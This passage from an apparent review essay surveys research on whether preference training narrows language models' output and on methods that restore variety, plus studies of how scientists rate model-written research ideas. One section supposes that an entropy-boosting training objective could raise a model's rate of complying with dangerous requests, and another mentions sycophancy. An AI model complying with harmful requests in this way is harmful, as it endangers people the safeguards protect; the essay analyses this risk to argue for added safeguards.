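If alignment requires conventional output, anything that makes a model's output more varied should also make it less accurate, less honest or less safe. If the narrowing is a side effect of particular training methods, a better prompt or training objective should restore variety with little loss of any of these. Since 2025, several research teams have tried changing prompts and training objectives. They usually measured the effect on quality but seldom the effect on safety, and only some of them used scientific tasks.

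### Asking for several answers at once

The simplest way to widen output is to change only the prompt. An assistant that gets five separate requests for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. In verbalized sampling, the user instead asks for five jokes at once "with their corresponding probabilities". The theory is that the typical reply to such a request contains a range of jokes. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.01. Lower thresholds gave more varied answers in tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

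*Verbalized Sampling* tested the prompt on 100 requests each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per request. In the table, the automatic score is one minus the average similarity in meaning between two answers, as a percentage. The human score is people's rating, from 1 to 4, of how different two answers were.

| Task and score | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
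|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on the automatic measure as asking for one answer at a time. But most of that gain came from asking for a list, and adding the probabilities raised the score by only another 6% to 20%. Human raters saw a clearer benefit from the probabilities in stories, where a plain list hardly helped. Both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the drop was smaller in larger models.

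The most informative test used Tülu 3 70B, because its base model is public. The base model scored 22.5 for diversity. After direct preference optimization, the model scored 5.3 when asked for single answers and about 15 with verbalized sampling, or 66.8% of the base model's score. Verbalized sampling changes the prompt and leaves the model's parameters alone, so much of the variety must have survived preference training.

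Accuracy and safety held up fairly well. On 300 factual questions, the top answer was right 33% of the time with verbalized sampling and 31% of the time with direct questions. On 353 harmful requests, the average refusal rate across six models was 97.5% with verbalized sampling and 98.2% without it, or about nine failures to refuse per model instead of six. The difference was not statistically significant. Refusing harmful requests is only part of alignment, and the test did not cover other parts, such as sycophancy.

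None of the tasks was a research task. The closest was writing 1,000 competition-style mathematics problems to train small models on, and there the extra variety was useful. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 27.2% on three mathematics tests before this training. Its average fell to 26.1% after training on problems that GPT-4.1 wrote one at a time, but rose to 30.5% with problems written in lists and 32.7% with problems written using verbalized sampling.

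Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that a model gave more varied sets of answers when asked to list as many valid answers as it could than when asked for only one or two at a time. Their main score is the total quality of the distinct answers in a set, divided by the highest total possible for a set of that size.

Liu and colleagues also found that the best model varied from question to question. On one set of open-ended questions, the best of 18 open models scored 23.8% of the maximum, while choosing the best model for each question would have scored 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model from the question reached 26.3%. A scientist could therefore gain something by using several models, despite their similarities, but it is hard to know in advance which one to use.

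One limit of prompting is that verbalized sampling seems to bring back the base model's bias toward common answers along with its variety. In a small test with the question "Name a US state", the probabilities that GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet gave each state were close to how often it appeared as an answer in a large collection of web text. If this holds for scientific questions, a hypothesis that was rare in the training data will get a low probability, and a list of five hypotheses may well leave it out.

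The second limit is that asking an assistant for variety recovers only part of what is missing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared stories written by Qwen and Llama base models with stories written by their assistant versions. Asking an assistant for several different stories at once increased variety, but the base model's stories were still more varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger assistants generally wrote less varied stories than smaller assistants. Closing the remaining gap probably requires training assistants differently.

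### Separating variety from caution

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the observation that the KL penalty does two jobs. It can be written as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = H(\pi,\pi_{ref}) - H(\pi)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the trained model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The second, the entropy, measures how varied its answers are. Standard preference training gives both the same weight, $\beta$, so developers cannot ask for more variety without also tying the model more closely to the reference model. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, written here as $\lambda$:

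$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \lambda H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{ref})$$

The best possible model then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \left[\pi_{ref}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)\right]^{\beta/\lambda}$$

The expression in brackets is the optimum of standard training, so setting $\lambda$ to twice $\beta$ takes the square root of the ratio between any two answers' probabilities. In the earlier example of three equally good hypotheses, the rarest one would appear about once in 450 answers, compared with about once in 165,000 under standard training with biased raters. The method weakens the effect of the raters' typicality bias but does not correct it, because the order of the answers stays the same and the rare hypothesis would still need the same lead in quality to overtake the common one.

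Soft Preference Learning resembles raising the temperature, which also flattens probabilities. But temperature works on one token at a time, so one bad choice can derail the rest of an answer. At a temperature of 1.4, a conventionally trained model in the study wrote a two-sentence story that broke down into fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers, and nonsensical answers start with a very low probability.

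Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and compared them on three measures of diversity and three of quality. On all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than direct preference optimization with a raised temperature. It beat more refined sampling methods on six of the nine. Quality fell as $\lambda$ rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense.

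In mathematics, the benefit depended on how hard the problem was. Standard training did best on easy and medium problems. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than standard training, and it needed only 84 attempts to match standard training's result with 128. One would expect this pattern if variety helps a search, because a problem that the usual approach solves doesn't need a second approach.

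The same experiments also measured calibration, which bears on honesty. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a 70% probability. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, direct preference optimization made the model worse calibrated than before preference training. Models trained with a large enough $\lambda$ were better calibrated than both the model trained with direct preference optimization and the model before preference training, with similar accuracy. At least in this case, a change that made output more varied also improved calibration.

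### Rewarding good answers that are rare

Soft Preference Learning makes every unlikely answer more likely, whether it is good or bad. MARA, the reward change that GX-Chen and colleagues proposed, raises only the good ones. Under the standard objective, two answers $a$ and $b$ end up equally likely if

$$r(a) + \beta\log\pi_{ref}(a) = r(b) + \beta\log\pi_{ref}(b)$$

MARA makes this hold for all answers above a chosen standard of quality. Its anchor is a good answer that the reference model often gives, and it adds enough to the reward of each rarer good answer to make up for that answer's lower probability. In the earlier example, the reference model gives a theorem's unusual proof a hundred times less often than the usual one, so the unusual proof needs a bonus of $\beta\ln 100$, or about 0.46 when $\beta$ is 0.1. An ideally trained model would then give the two proofs equally often, instead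 of 99% and 1% of the time.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that MARA increased diversity with no loss in quality, both in language models and in a chemical language model that designs molecules. The molecule result is closer to scientific work than a test on jokes. Chemists often want many different candidates, because a molecule that meets the design criteria may still prove toxic or impossible to make. But MARA relies on a score to separate good answers from bad ones, so if the score is wrong, it also spreads the model's output over bad answers that score well. It also equalises the probability of texts rather than ideas, so a proof that can be worded in many ways will still come up more often than one that can't.

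*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses the difference between texts and ideas more directly. It describes a method called MoDA, which gives one model several numbered roles through instructions such as "You are role 3". In training, six roles answer the same prompt, and each answer earns a reward for quality plus a reward for its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five. An answer earns the second reward only if it passes a quality threshold, which the method sets for each prompt by scoring five answers from the original model. Penalties discourage superficial ways of being different, such as switching languages or writing at great length. After training, users can assign roles to get varied answers or leave them out to get the ordinary assistant.

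The starting model was Qwen3 8B. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, it named 18 different shades before training and 40 after. Across four sets of open-ended prompts, the main diversity score rose by 155%. Two of the sets, HypoBench and PreScience, cover scientific ideation, which few widening methods have been tested on. However, the diversity score measures distance in meaning, which the training also rewarded, so part of its rise may reflect training towards the test. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10 percentage points, so there was no visible loss of quality.

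Springer and colleagues separated what a model writes about from how well it writes. They added short notes to pretraining documents, with details such as the topic, the field and the people involved, so that the model learned to produce a note before each text. Each post-training example also contained a note, but the developers excluded the notes from the training signal. The model therefore learned to write better answers for a given note without learning to prefer the kinds of notes common in the post-training data. In the best case, diversity fell only a sixth as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary post-training had removed. The main drawback is that the notes must be added during pretraining, so developers can't use the method to repair an existing assistant.

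Wider output may also help a model during training. In reinforcement learning, a model that keeps making the same attempt gets feedback on only one approach. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce varied answers on demand and reports that this kept their attempts varied during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

### How little of this measured safety

Of these methods, only verbalized sampling has a reported test on harmful requests. Evaluations of the training methods measured diversity, quality, calibration and problem solving. Slocum and colleagues did score answers with a reward model trained on preferences for helpful and harmless replies, but an average score can be high even when a few answers are dangerous.

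Soft Preference Learning could make rare unsafe responses more common. Suppose standard training leaves a model complying with a dangerous request once for every 10,000 times it refuses. Setting $\lambda$ to twice $\beta$ takes the square root of those odds, so the model would comply once for every 100 refusals. These numbers are invented, and real models do not reach the optimum exactly, but the objective has no term that distinguishes rare hypotheses from rare safety failures. Developers would need to exempt harmful requests from the flattening or add a separate safeguard.

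Such a safeguard would fit naturally into MARA and MoDA, which reward variety only among answers that pass a quality test. If that test reliably rejects harmful answers, developers could in principle widen the range of scientific answers without widening the range of harmful ones. Nobody has yet shown this for a method that changes training, but giving the trained models the same 353 requests would be a fairly easy way to check.

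### Whether avoiding falsehoods makes a model less inventive

Making a model more honest might narrow its ideas even if preference training does not. A new hypothesis connects things that the literature has not connected, and so does a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A method that suppresses hallucinations might therefore suppress new hypotheses too.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected to find this but got a more mixed result. They tested three methods of reducing hallucination on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In chain of verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. DoLa picks each token by subtracting an earlier layer's predictions from the final layer's. Retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the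 prompt.

In the first task, models solved programming problems under growing restrictions. The score was the share of techniques in a solution that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions. In the second, models wrote stories under up to 39 constraints, and the score measured how rarely they repeated phrases. The table shows the change in score relative to the same model without the method.

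| Method | Unusual techniques in programs | Varied wording in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | Up to +12.5% in the smallest model, +2% to +4% in two others, −3% to +2% in Mistral 7B | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | Mostly −0.5% to −2.5% | −2% to −8% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

None of the methods much changed how often the models completed the tasks correctly. Chain of verification raised the creativity scores and DoLa lowered them, so reducing hallucination does not in itself seem to make a model less inventive. The difference may come from when each method acts. Chain of verification lets the model write a draft before questioning it, while DoLa interferes with every word as the model writes. Banerjee and colleagues also found that activity in early layers best predicted unusual solutions, and DoLa subtracts the influence of those layers.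 When they strengthened the layers most associated with creativity and weakened those least associated with it, the creativity scores rose without a loss of correctness.

Most of the effects are small, and the measures are only rough proxies for scientific originality. A program can score well for unusual techniques even if it does not work. Neither task involved scientific hypotheses, although the study presents its results as guidance for scientists.

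### A theory of discovery and rare facts

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact reason to expect some connection between discovery and error. Its theory starts from "monofacts", which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. A long-standing statistical method uses things seen only once to estimate how much is still unseen. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, the next bird is quite likely to belong to a new species, but that is unlikely if the birdwatcher has seen every species on their list many times.

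Earlier work by Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to show that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate of at least roughly $m$, the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents. The total probability that a calibrated model assigns to unseen statements is about right, but the model cannot separate the true ones from the false ones. Their proof assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be true, which makes discovery almost impossible.

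Uzunoglu and colleagues replaced that assumption with a frontier of plausible candidates. Given the training data, each candidate on the frontier has a probability of being true between $a$ and $b$, while almost everything beyond the frontier is false. Let $D$ be the probability that the model produces a true statement from the frontier, $c$ its calibration error, and $\ell$ the share of its unseen statements that fall beyond the frontier. Leaving out some terms that are usually small, the theory gives

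$$a(1-\ell)(m-c) \le D \le b(m+c)$$

Suppose that a fifth of the training documents contain a monofact, that candidates on the frontier have a 10% to 30% chance of being true, and that half of the model's new statements fall beyond the frontier. With perfect calibration, 1% to 6% of the model's output would be discoveries. For each discovery, the model would also produce about two to nine false statements from the frontier, because the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods there lies between $a/(1-a)$ and $b/(1-b)$, where $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$. A model could improve this ratio by staying close to what is known, but its discoveries would then be more incremental.

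The proof relies on the strong assumptions that each training document contains one statement, that all of those statements are true, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. It also requires a way of grouping statements by confidence that never puts a frontier candidate in the same group as a known fact. Web text plainly breaks the first two assumptions, so the formula is better as an explanation than for predicting how many discoveries a commercial model will make.

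To test the main claim, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on scientific data with different shares of monofacts. In one task, the models proposed chemical formulas for materials with specified properties. In the other, they proposed changes to DNA sequences that would produce a desired pattern of gene regulation. An output counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a test answer from after the model's knowledge cutoff. A higher share of monofacts led to more discoveries in both tasks and in two families of models, and the variety of the training data did not explain this effect. Training repeatedly on the same data made the models less well calibrated and weakened the effect.

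Under this theory, a model that never produces an unseen falsehood would also never produce an unseen truth. Discovery therefore conflicts with being right every time, but it need not conflict with honesty, because the theory counts every false statement as a hallucination, however the model presents it. A scientist who proposes ten mechanisms and says that most are probably wrong has not been dishonest about the nine that fail. An aligned system could do the same, and a laboratory or proof checker could find the one that works. Discovery would conflict with honesty only if developers trained models to avoid false statements so strictly that the models stopped offering conjectures at all.

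### Keeping knowledge from a model

Some conventional answers come from knowing how a problem is usually solved. "The Value of Not Knowing", a preprint from Lila Sciences, a company that develops AI for science, tests whether ignorance could help. According to Nautilus, the company's researchers produced ignorant models in two ways. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on unrelated material until it lost most of its knowledge of a chosen topic. They also trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with the topic removed.

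The researchers then prompted these models to invent something in the field they lacked knowledge of, such as a way to clean teeth. The models' ideas included a "tongue stone", which the user pushes around the mouth with the tongue, and a mouth-cleaning drone. A second model with normal knowledge acted as a mentor and made the ideas more practical, for instance by giving the stone a slightly porous coating to wipe away plaque. Ideas from the models without this knowledge scored as more original than those from a normal model. They also did better than those from a model told to pretend not to know the topic, which suggests that some knowledge still shapes a model's answers even when a prompt tells it to ignore that knowledge.

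The approach failed on neuroevolution, a technical field in which programs evolve the design of neural networks. The researchers attributed this to their small models, which they said lacked the general intelligence a newcomer to the subject still needs. The study covered only four topics, and another AI model judged the creativity of the ideas. It did not test safety, and its reported successes were household inventions rather than scientific hypotheses. Still, removing knowledge of a topic does not undo any preference training a model has had, so the gain suggests that some conventionality comes from what a model has read.

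### Searching where researchers are unlikely to look

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) mapped a field to find ideas that its researchers were unlikely to have. They collected 16,068 papers on language models and had a language model break each one into short descriptions of its techniques. They then grouped similar descriptions into 273 "idea atoms", each a recurring method or mechanism. The average paper contained between three and four idea atoms.

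They then trained two small models on these atoms. The first estimates coherence, meaning how plausible it is that a set of atoms would appear together in one paper. The second estimates availability, meaning how close the set is to the past work of existing authors. It compares the set with 39,791 authors and takes the median similarity among the closest ones, so that a single researcher with very broad interests cannot make an idea count as available. After putting both estimates on a common scale, with $C$ for coherence and $U$ for unavailability, the method ranks each set by

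$$0.3\,C + 0.7\,U$$

Artiles and colleagues scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms on both coherence and unavailability, because maximising coherence alone would return ordinary papers and maximising unavailability alone would return combinations that make no sense. They kept the best 300 sets, and Claude Opus 4.7 turned each into a short research proposal. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose their own sets from the same list of atoms, with instructions to be novel but feasible. The search produced more varied ideas than either model did, even when the model could see all of its own earlier choices. On average, people rated the search's ideas as highly as those of the strongest competitor.

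The team also rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and tested whether it could pick out combinations that appeared in 2025 papers. Its top picks, less than 1% of all candidates, contained such combinations 35.9 times as often as chance would predict. For strictly novel combinations, the best figure was 3.24 times. This test is better evidence of coherence than of unavailability, because any combination published in 2025 was evidently available to at least one research team.

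The study did not test safety, and it covered only research on language models, a field where papers are easy to collect and many ideas can be tested on a computer. But it helps locate the problem, because the same post-trained assistant wrote the proposals for every method, and the differences came from who or what chose the ingredients. Claude Opus 4.7 could write a coherent proposal around an unusual combination when a search supplied one, but it was less likely to pick a wide range of such combinations itself.

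## How scientists rate machine-written ideas, and how the ideas fare in practice

Most experiments on making a model's output more varied score that output with a program or another model. Working scientists can judge something closer to what matters, such as whether an idea is new to them and whether they would spend time on it. In one large study, they rated a model's ideas as more novel than other researchers' ideas, but the advantage disappeared after people carried the ideas out. The ratings also show what scientists reward, which matters because developers could train future models on such ratings.

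### A blind comparison with researchers' own ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large blind comparison between research ideas from a language model and from experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. They restricted the ideas to new ways of prompting language models, because one researcher can test such an idea in a few months with little computing power. Of the 104 researchers who took part, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both.

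The writers chose from seven topics, such as factual accuracy, programming and mathematics. They had ten days to fill in a template with a problem, a method and a step-by-step plan of experiments. Each received $300, and the five best-rated ideas earned another $1,000 each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on the same topics with the same template. For each topic, it searched the literature and wrote 4,000 brief ideas. The system then removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by having the model compare them in pairs. A language model rewrote every proposal in one style to hide its source. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human and machine proposals apart were right half the time.

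Reviewers scored three sets of 49 ideas on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers wrote one set, another contained the model's top-ranked ideas, and for the third, Si chose the best of the model's ideas by hand.

| Average score | Researchers' ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
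| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's advantage in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could easily be due to chance. The novelty result is evidence against the view that alignment training leaves a model with only conventional ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been through preference and safety training, and specialists still found its ideas less conventional than their colleagues'.

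The comparison was not quite even, however, because the researchers submitted ordinary ideas while the model's were the ones it ranked highest. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model's 49 ideas came from about 1,400 distinct candidates across the seven topics. Its ranking was rough, though, since only 17 of its 49 top ideas were also among Si's choices.

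The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of papers about language models at a leading machine learning conference agreed 72% of the time, but they could see experimental results.

The model also repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it wrote for each topic, only about 200 were not near-duplicates of an earlier one, even though the prompt listed the titles of its earlier ideas and told it to avoid them. Each new batch contained fewer new ideas than the last, until the total levelled off. Novelty and diversity are therefore different, since a model can produce ideas that reviewers find novel but produce few distinct ones. The study included no base model, so we cannot tell from it whether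 post-training caused the repetition.

These reviewers did not appear to penalize novelty. Their overall scores correlated at 0.73 with their novelty scores and only 0.10 with their feasibility scores. But novelty scores are opinions, and they also correlated with excitement scores (0.72), so some reviewers may have called an idea novel partly because they liked it.

### What happened when people carried the ideas out

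Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how good the ideas were by having other researchers carry them out. Each of 43 researchers named preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning its source. The model had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a paper of at least four pages. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects blind.

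| Average score | Researchers' ideas: proposal | Researchers' ideas: finished project | Model's ideas: proposal | Model's ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The researchers' ideas kept almost the same scores on every measure except the overall score. On every measure, the model's ideas lost between one and two points, significantly more than the researchers' ideas did. They also finished with lower scores than the researchers' ideas, but that difference could be due to chance when each project's scores are averaged and counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's advantage disappeared, but weaker evidence that its ideas were worse.

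Careless work on the model's ideas probably doesn't explain the drop. People spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113. But the reviewers, who didn't know which ideas were the model's, gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for faithfulness to the original idea.

Chance may explain part of the drop. The model's ideas that people carried out had higher proposal scores than its ideas in general, with 6.00 for expected effectiveness instead of about 5.5. When raters are as inconsistent as these were, unusually high scores tend to fall when the ideas are rated again. Even starting from 5.5, though, effectiveness would drop by about 1.4 points, compared with 0.3 for the researchers' ideas calculated in the same way.

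The written reviews suggest a better explanation. Reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work and said the idea would be exciting if it did. Those who reviewed finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and one marked down a method called Empathetic Cascading Networks because it hardly improved on simply prompting a model to be empathetic. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

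The model was also worse than the researchers at judging what one person could do in three months. One of its proposals called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer of the proposal singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness. Six of the model's ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, while none of the researchers' ideas did. Leaving out those six projects did not change the main result.

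It is less clear why the novelty score should fall, since testing an idea doesn't change how much it resembles earlier work. A full paper may make that resemblance easier to see, which would mean reviewers first rated the ideas as more novel partly because the descriptions were vague. Or reviewers who see a method fail may rate it lower on everything, including novelty. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

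The result fits Demski's warning about plausible but poor research output. But these researchers carried out no ideas from a base model, so the study cannot show whether preference training made the proposals more persuasive than their quality justified. The ideas also all concerned prompting and came from a model released in 2024. Si and colleagues do not claim the gap would be the same in other sciences.

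### Authors judging hypotheses about their own research

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists in fields beyond AI research to rate hypotheses that language models had written about questions the scientists had studied themselves. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023 (68% in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry) and invited the 112,101 authors they could reach. About 6% (6,749 people) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

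For each preprint, a model extracted the background, the central puzzle and the authors' hypotheses. One puzzle was why borrowers who take out loans as a group, each liable for the others, repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. The authors hypothesized that group members monitor and pressure one another. The researchers discarded any background or puzzle with a sentence too similar to the authors' hypothesis, then gave what remained to 26 models from eight companies. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two were "deep research" systems that also search the web.

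Authors who passed a test of whether they understood the rating scales each rated five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. The researchers chose the five that differed most in meaning, so the authors saw a more varied selection than a user of any one model would.

To find out what made an author want to adopt one hypothesis over another, Bao and colleagues compared each rating with the same author's average. This removes the effect of some people giving higher scores to everything. In simplified form, the result was

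$$\text{adoption} = 0.31\,p + 0.13\,f + 0.12\,n + 1.28\,s + \text{(terms for the author)}$$

Here $p$, $f$ and $n$ are how far the hypothesis was above the author's average for probability, feasibility and novelty. The term $s$ is the same difference for similarity in meaning to the author's own hypothesis. A program scored this similarity on a scale where 1 means identical.

Each extra point an author gave a hypothesis for probability raised their willingness to adopt it by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for each extra point for novelty. A hypothesis rated one point less probable therefore had to be rated about two and a half points more novel to make up for it. Authors still tended to prefer the more novel of two hypotheses that they found equally feasible, probable and close to their own.

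The 1.28 for similarity is on a different scale from the other numbers, because a full point of similarity is nearly the whole range. A more realistic rise of 0.1 went with a novelty rating about 0.32 points lower, a feasibility rating 0.23 points higher and a probability rating 0.34 points higher. With these changes and the rise in similarity itself, the formula gives a net increase of roughly 0.23 points in willingness to adopt, even after the lower novelty rating takes away about 0.04. Authors thus recognised that hypotheses like their own were less novel, but were more willing to adopt them.

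The authors may have preferred familiar ideas, or they may have had evidence for them. They had already tested their own hypotheses and written up the results, and someone with data showing that group members monitor one another has good reason to think a similar hypothesis is true. That could explain the higher probability ratings, but it explains less well the direct effect of similarity, which remained after the researchers controlled for all three quality ratings.

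Researchers in biology and medicine were more cautious than social scientists, giving probability a weight of about 0.33, compared with 0.27. Bao and colleagues suggest that risky ideas are harder to justify in the life sciences because failed experiments are expensive. Social scientists rated the models' hypotheses as less novel, feasible and probable than other scientists did. Highly cited social scientists were noticeably less willing than their less-cited colleagues to adopt the models' ideas, while citations made little difference in the other fields.

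So few people answered that the sample could be unrepresentative. Respondents resembled non-respondents in academic age, publications, citations, earlier use of AI and research topic, and weighting the answers to match everyone invited hardly changed the results. It is harder to check whether people with strong opinions about AI-written hypotheses, for or against, were more likely to reply, and they may have been.

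### Wider ideas from reasoning models, but few null hypotheses

When given the same puzzle, chat models produced more similar hypotheses than any other group. Reasoning models differed more from one another and from the chat models, and they covered a wider range of ideas. Model size alone did not explain these differences. The data do not support a firm comparison between reasoning models' range of ideas and people's.

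This complicates the idea that more post-training means narrower output, because reasoning models have typically had more of it, much of it with verifiable rewards. The finding and the Olmo 3 results, in which models that learned to write out their reasoning lost most of the base model's diversity, could both hold because the studies measured different things. The Olmo study compared 16 answers from one model to one prompt, while Bao and colleagues compared different models on the same puzzle and mapped each model's ideas across many puzzles. A model could give much the same hypothesis every time someone asks about group loans, yet still differ from every other model. Bao and colleagues' comparison also wasn't controlled, since the reasoning models and chat models differed in much more than their use of reasoning.

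Null hypotheses, which state that two things are unrelated or that something has no effect, were uncommon in the preprints. All 26 models proposed them even less often, including the systems that could search the web. In the lending example, a null hypothesis would be that shared liability makes no difference to repayment, and that the two groups of borrowers differ in some way nobody has measured.

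Null hypotheses matter here because proposing one is among the simplest ways to disagree with a field. Wolf wanted AI systems to raise the possibility that everyone is wrong, and a system that never suggests that an expected effect is missing would fall short of that. To explain the lack of null hypotheses, Bao and colleagues point to the training data rather than alignment training. Scientists tend to leave null results unpublished, and knowledge of what didn't work stays in laboratory notebooks and rejected grant applications, which never enter the training data. If they are right, a base model would have the same gap, but the researchers tested only models trained to follow instructions, so they could not check.

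The way the researchers posed the task may also have contributed. The prompt asked for "publishable" hypotheses, and null results are hard to publish. Many puzzles were also worded as if an effect existed. One, which the researchers used as a model of good phrasing, was how androgen levels influence stomach disease. Answering that they don't would mean rejecting the question. A sycophantic assistant would be especially reluctant to do that, but even an honest one might reasonably answer the question as the scientist put it. The authors had not written their own hypotheses in reply to these prompts, so the wording could not have discouraged them from proposing null results. A fairer test would be to tell the models that the expected effect may not exist and see whether the gap closes.

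The count of null hypotheses depends on a program that learned to recognise them from 2,000 examples written by a language model. It was right 99.5% of the time on similar examples. Scientists may express a null hypothesis less directly, for instance by saying that an earlier finding reflects poor measurement, and the program could miss those cases. The count would then be too low, though not necessarily by more for models than for people.

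### How reviewers treated novelty before language models

Scientists were cautious about new ideas before language models existed. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied this caution in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by redesigning a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition asked for new approaches to diseases of the endocrine system, the glands that produce hormones, and drew 150 proposals. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished medical researchers, which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was reading it.

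The researchers measured novelty from the text of the proposals instead of asking for opinions. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. The researchers then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. A proposal that linked a familiar hormone to a technique nobody had used on it would score higher than one that linked the hormone to a familiar disease.

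In a sample of 689 scores with detailed information on the applicants, the most novel proposal was predicted to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. Evaluators apparently preferred moderate novelty, since a little more of it raised scores among the less novel proposals, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

An earlier version of the work, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), put the penalty at 4.5 percentile points of rank for each standard deviation of novelty. Novel proposals seeming less feasible could explain only a minority of this penalty. In the published study, Boudreau and colleagues argue that evaluators misread ideas outside what they know, but the study could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. If most of these proposals fail, low scores may be accurate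 forecasts, even if relying on them means rejecting the few that would have mattered most.

In the same experiment, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the nearest and most distant evaluators. The researchers attribute this to specialists noticing more faults. The result does not fit the idea that experts simply prefer what is familiar, but it is compatible with the survey by Bao and colleagues, because a specialist in thyroid disease may be hard on other people's thyroid proposals and still favor a hypothesis that resembles their own.

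The grant study seems to conflict more directly with the comparison of prompting ideas, where overall scores rose with novelty. But the stakes differed, since a grant panel awards real money, while reviewing a prompting idea takes half an hour. The studies also measured novelty differently. In the study of prompting ideas and the survey of authors, the people who rated an idea also judged its novelty, whereas the grant study measured novelty using a database. Scientists may reward novelty they recognise and mark down ideas that are unusual in ways they find hard to place. This would be the limit described in the argument that overseers can reward only what they recognise as good.

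### Whether training on expert ratings would teach caution

Scientists could replace raters who favour typical text. But if scientists prefer ideas close to what they already believe, training a model on their ratings would teach it the same preference.

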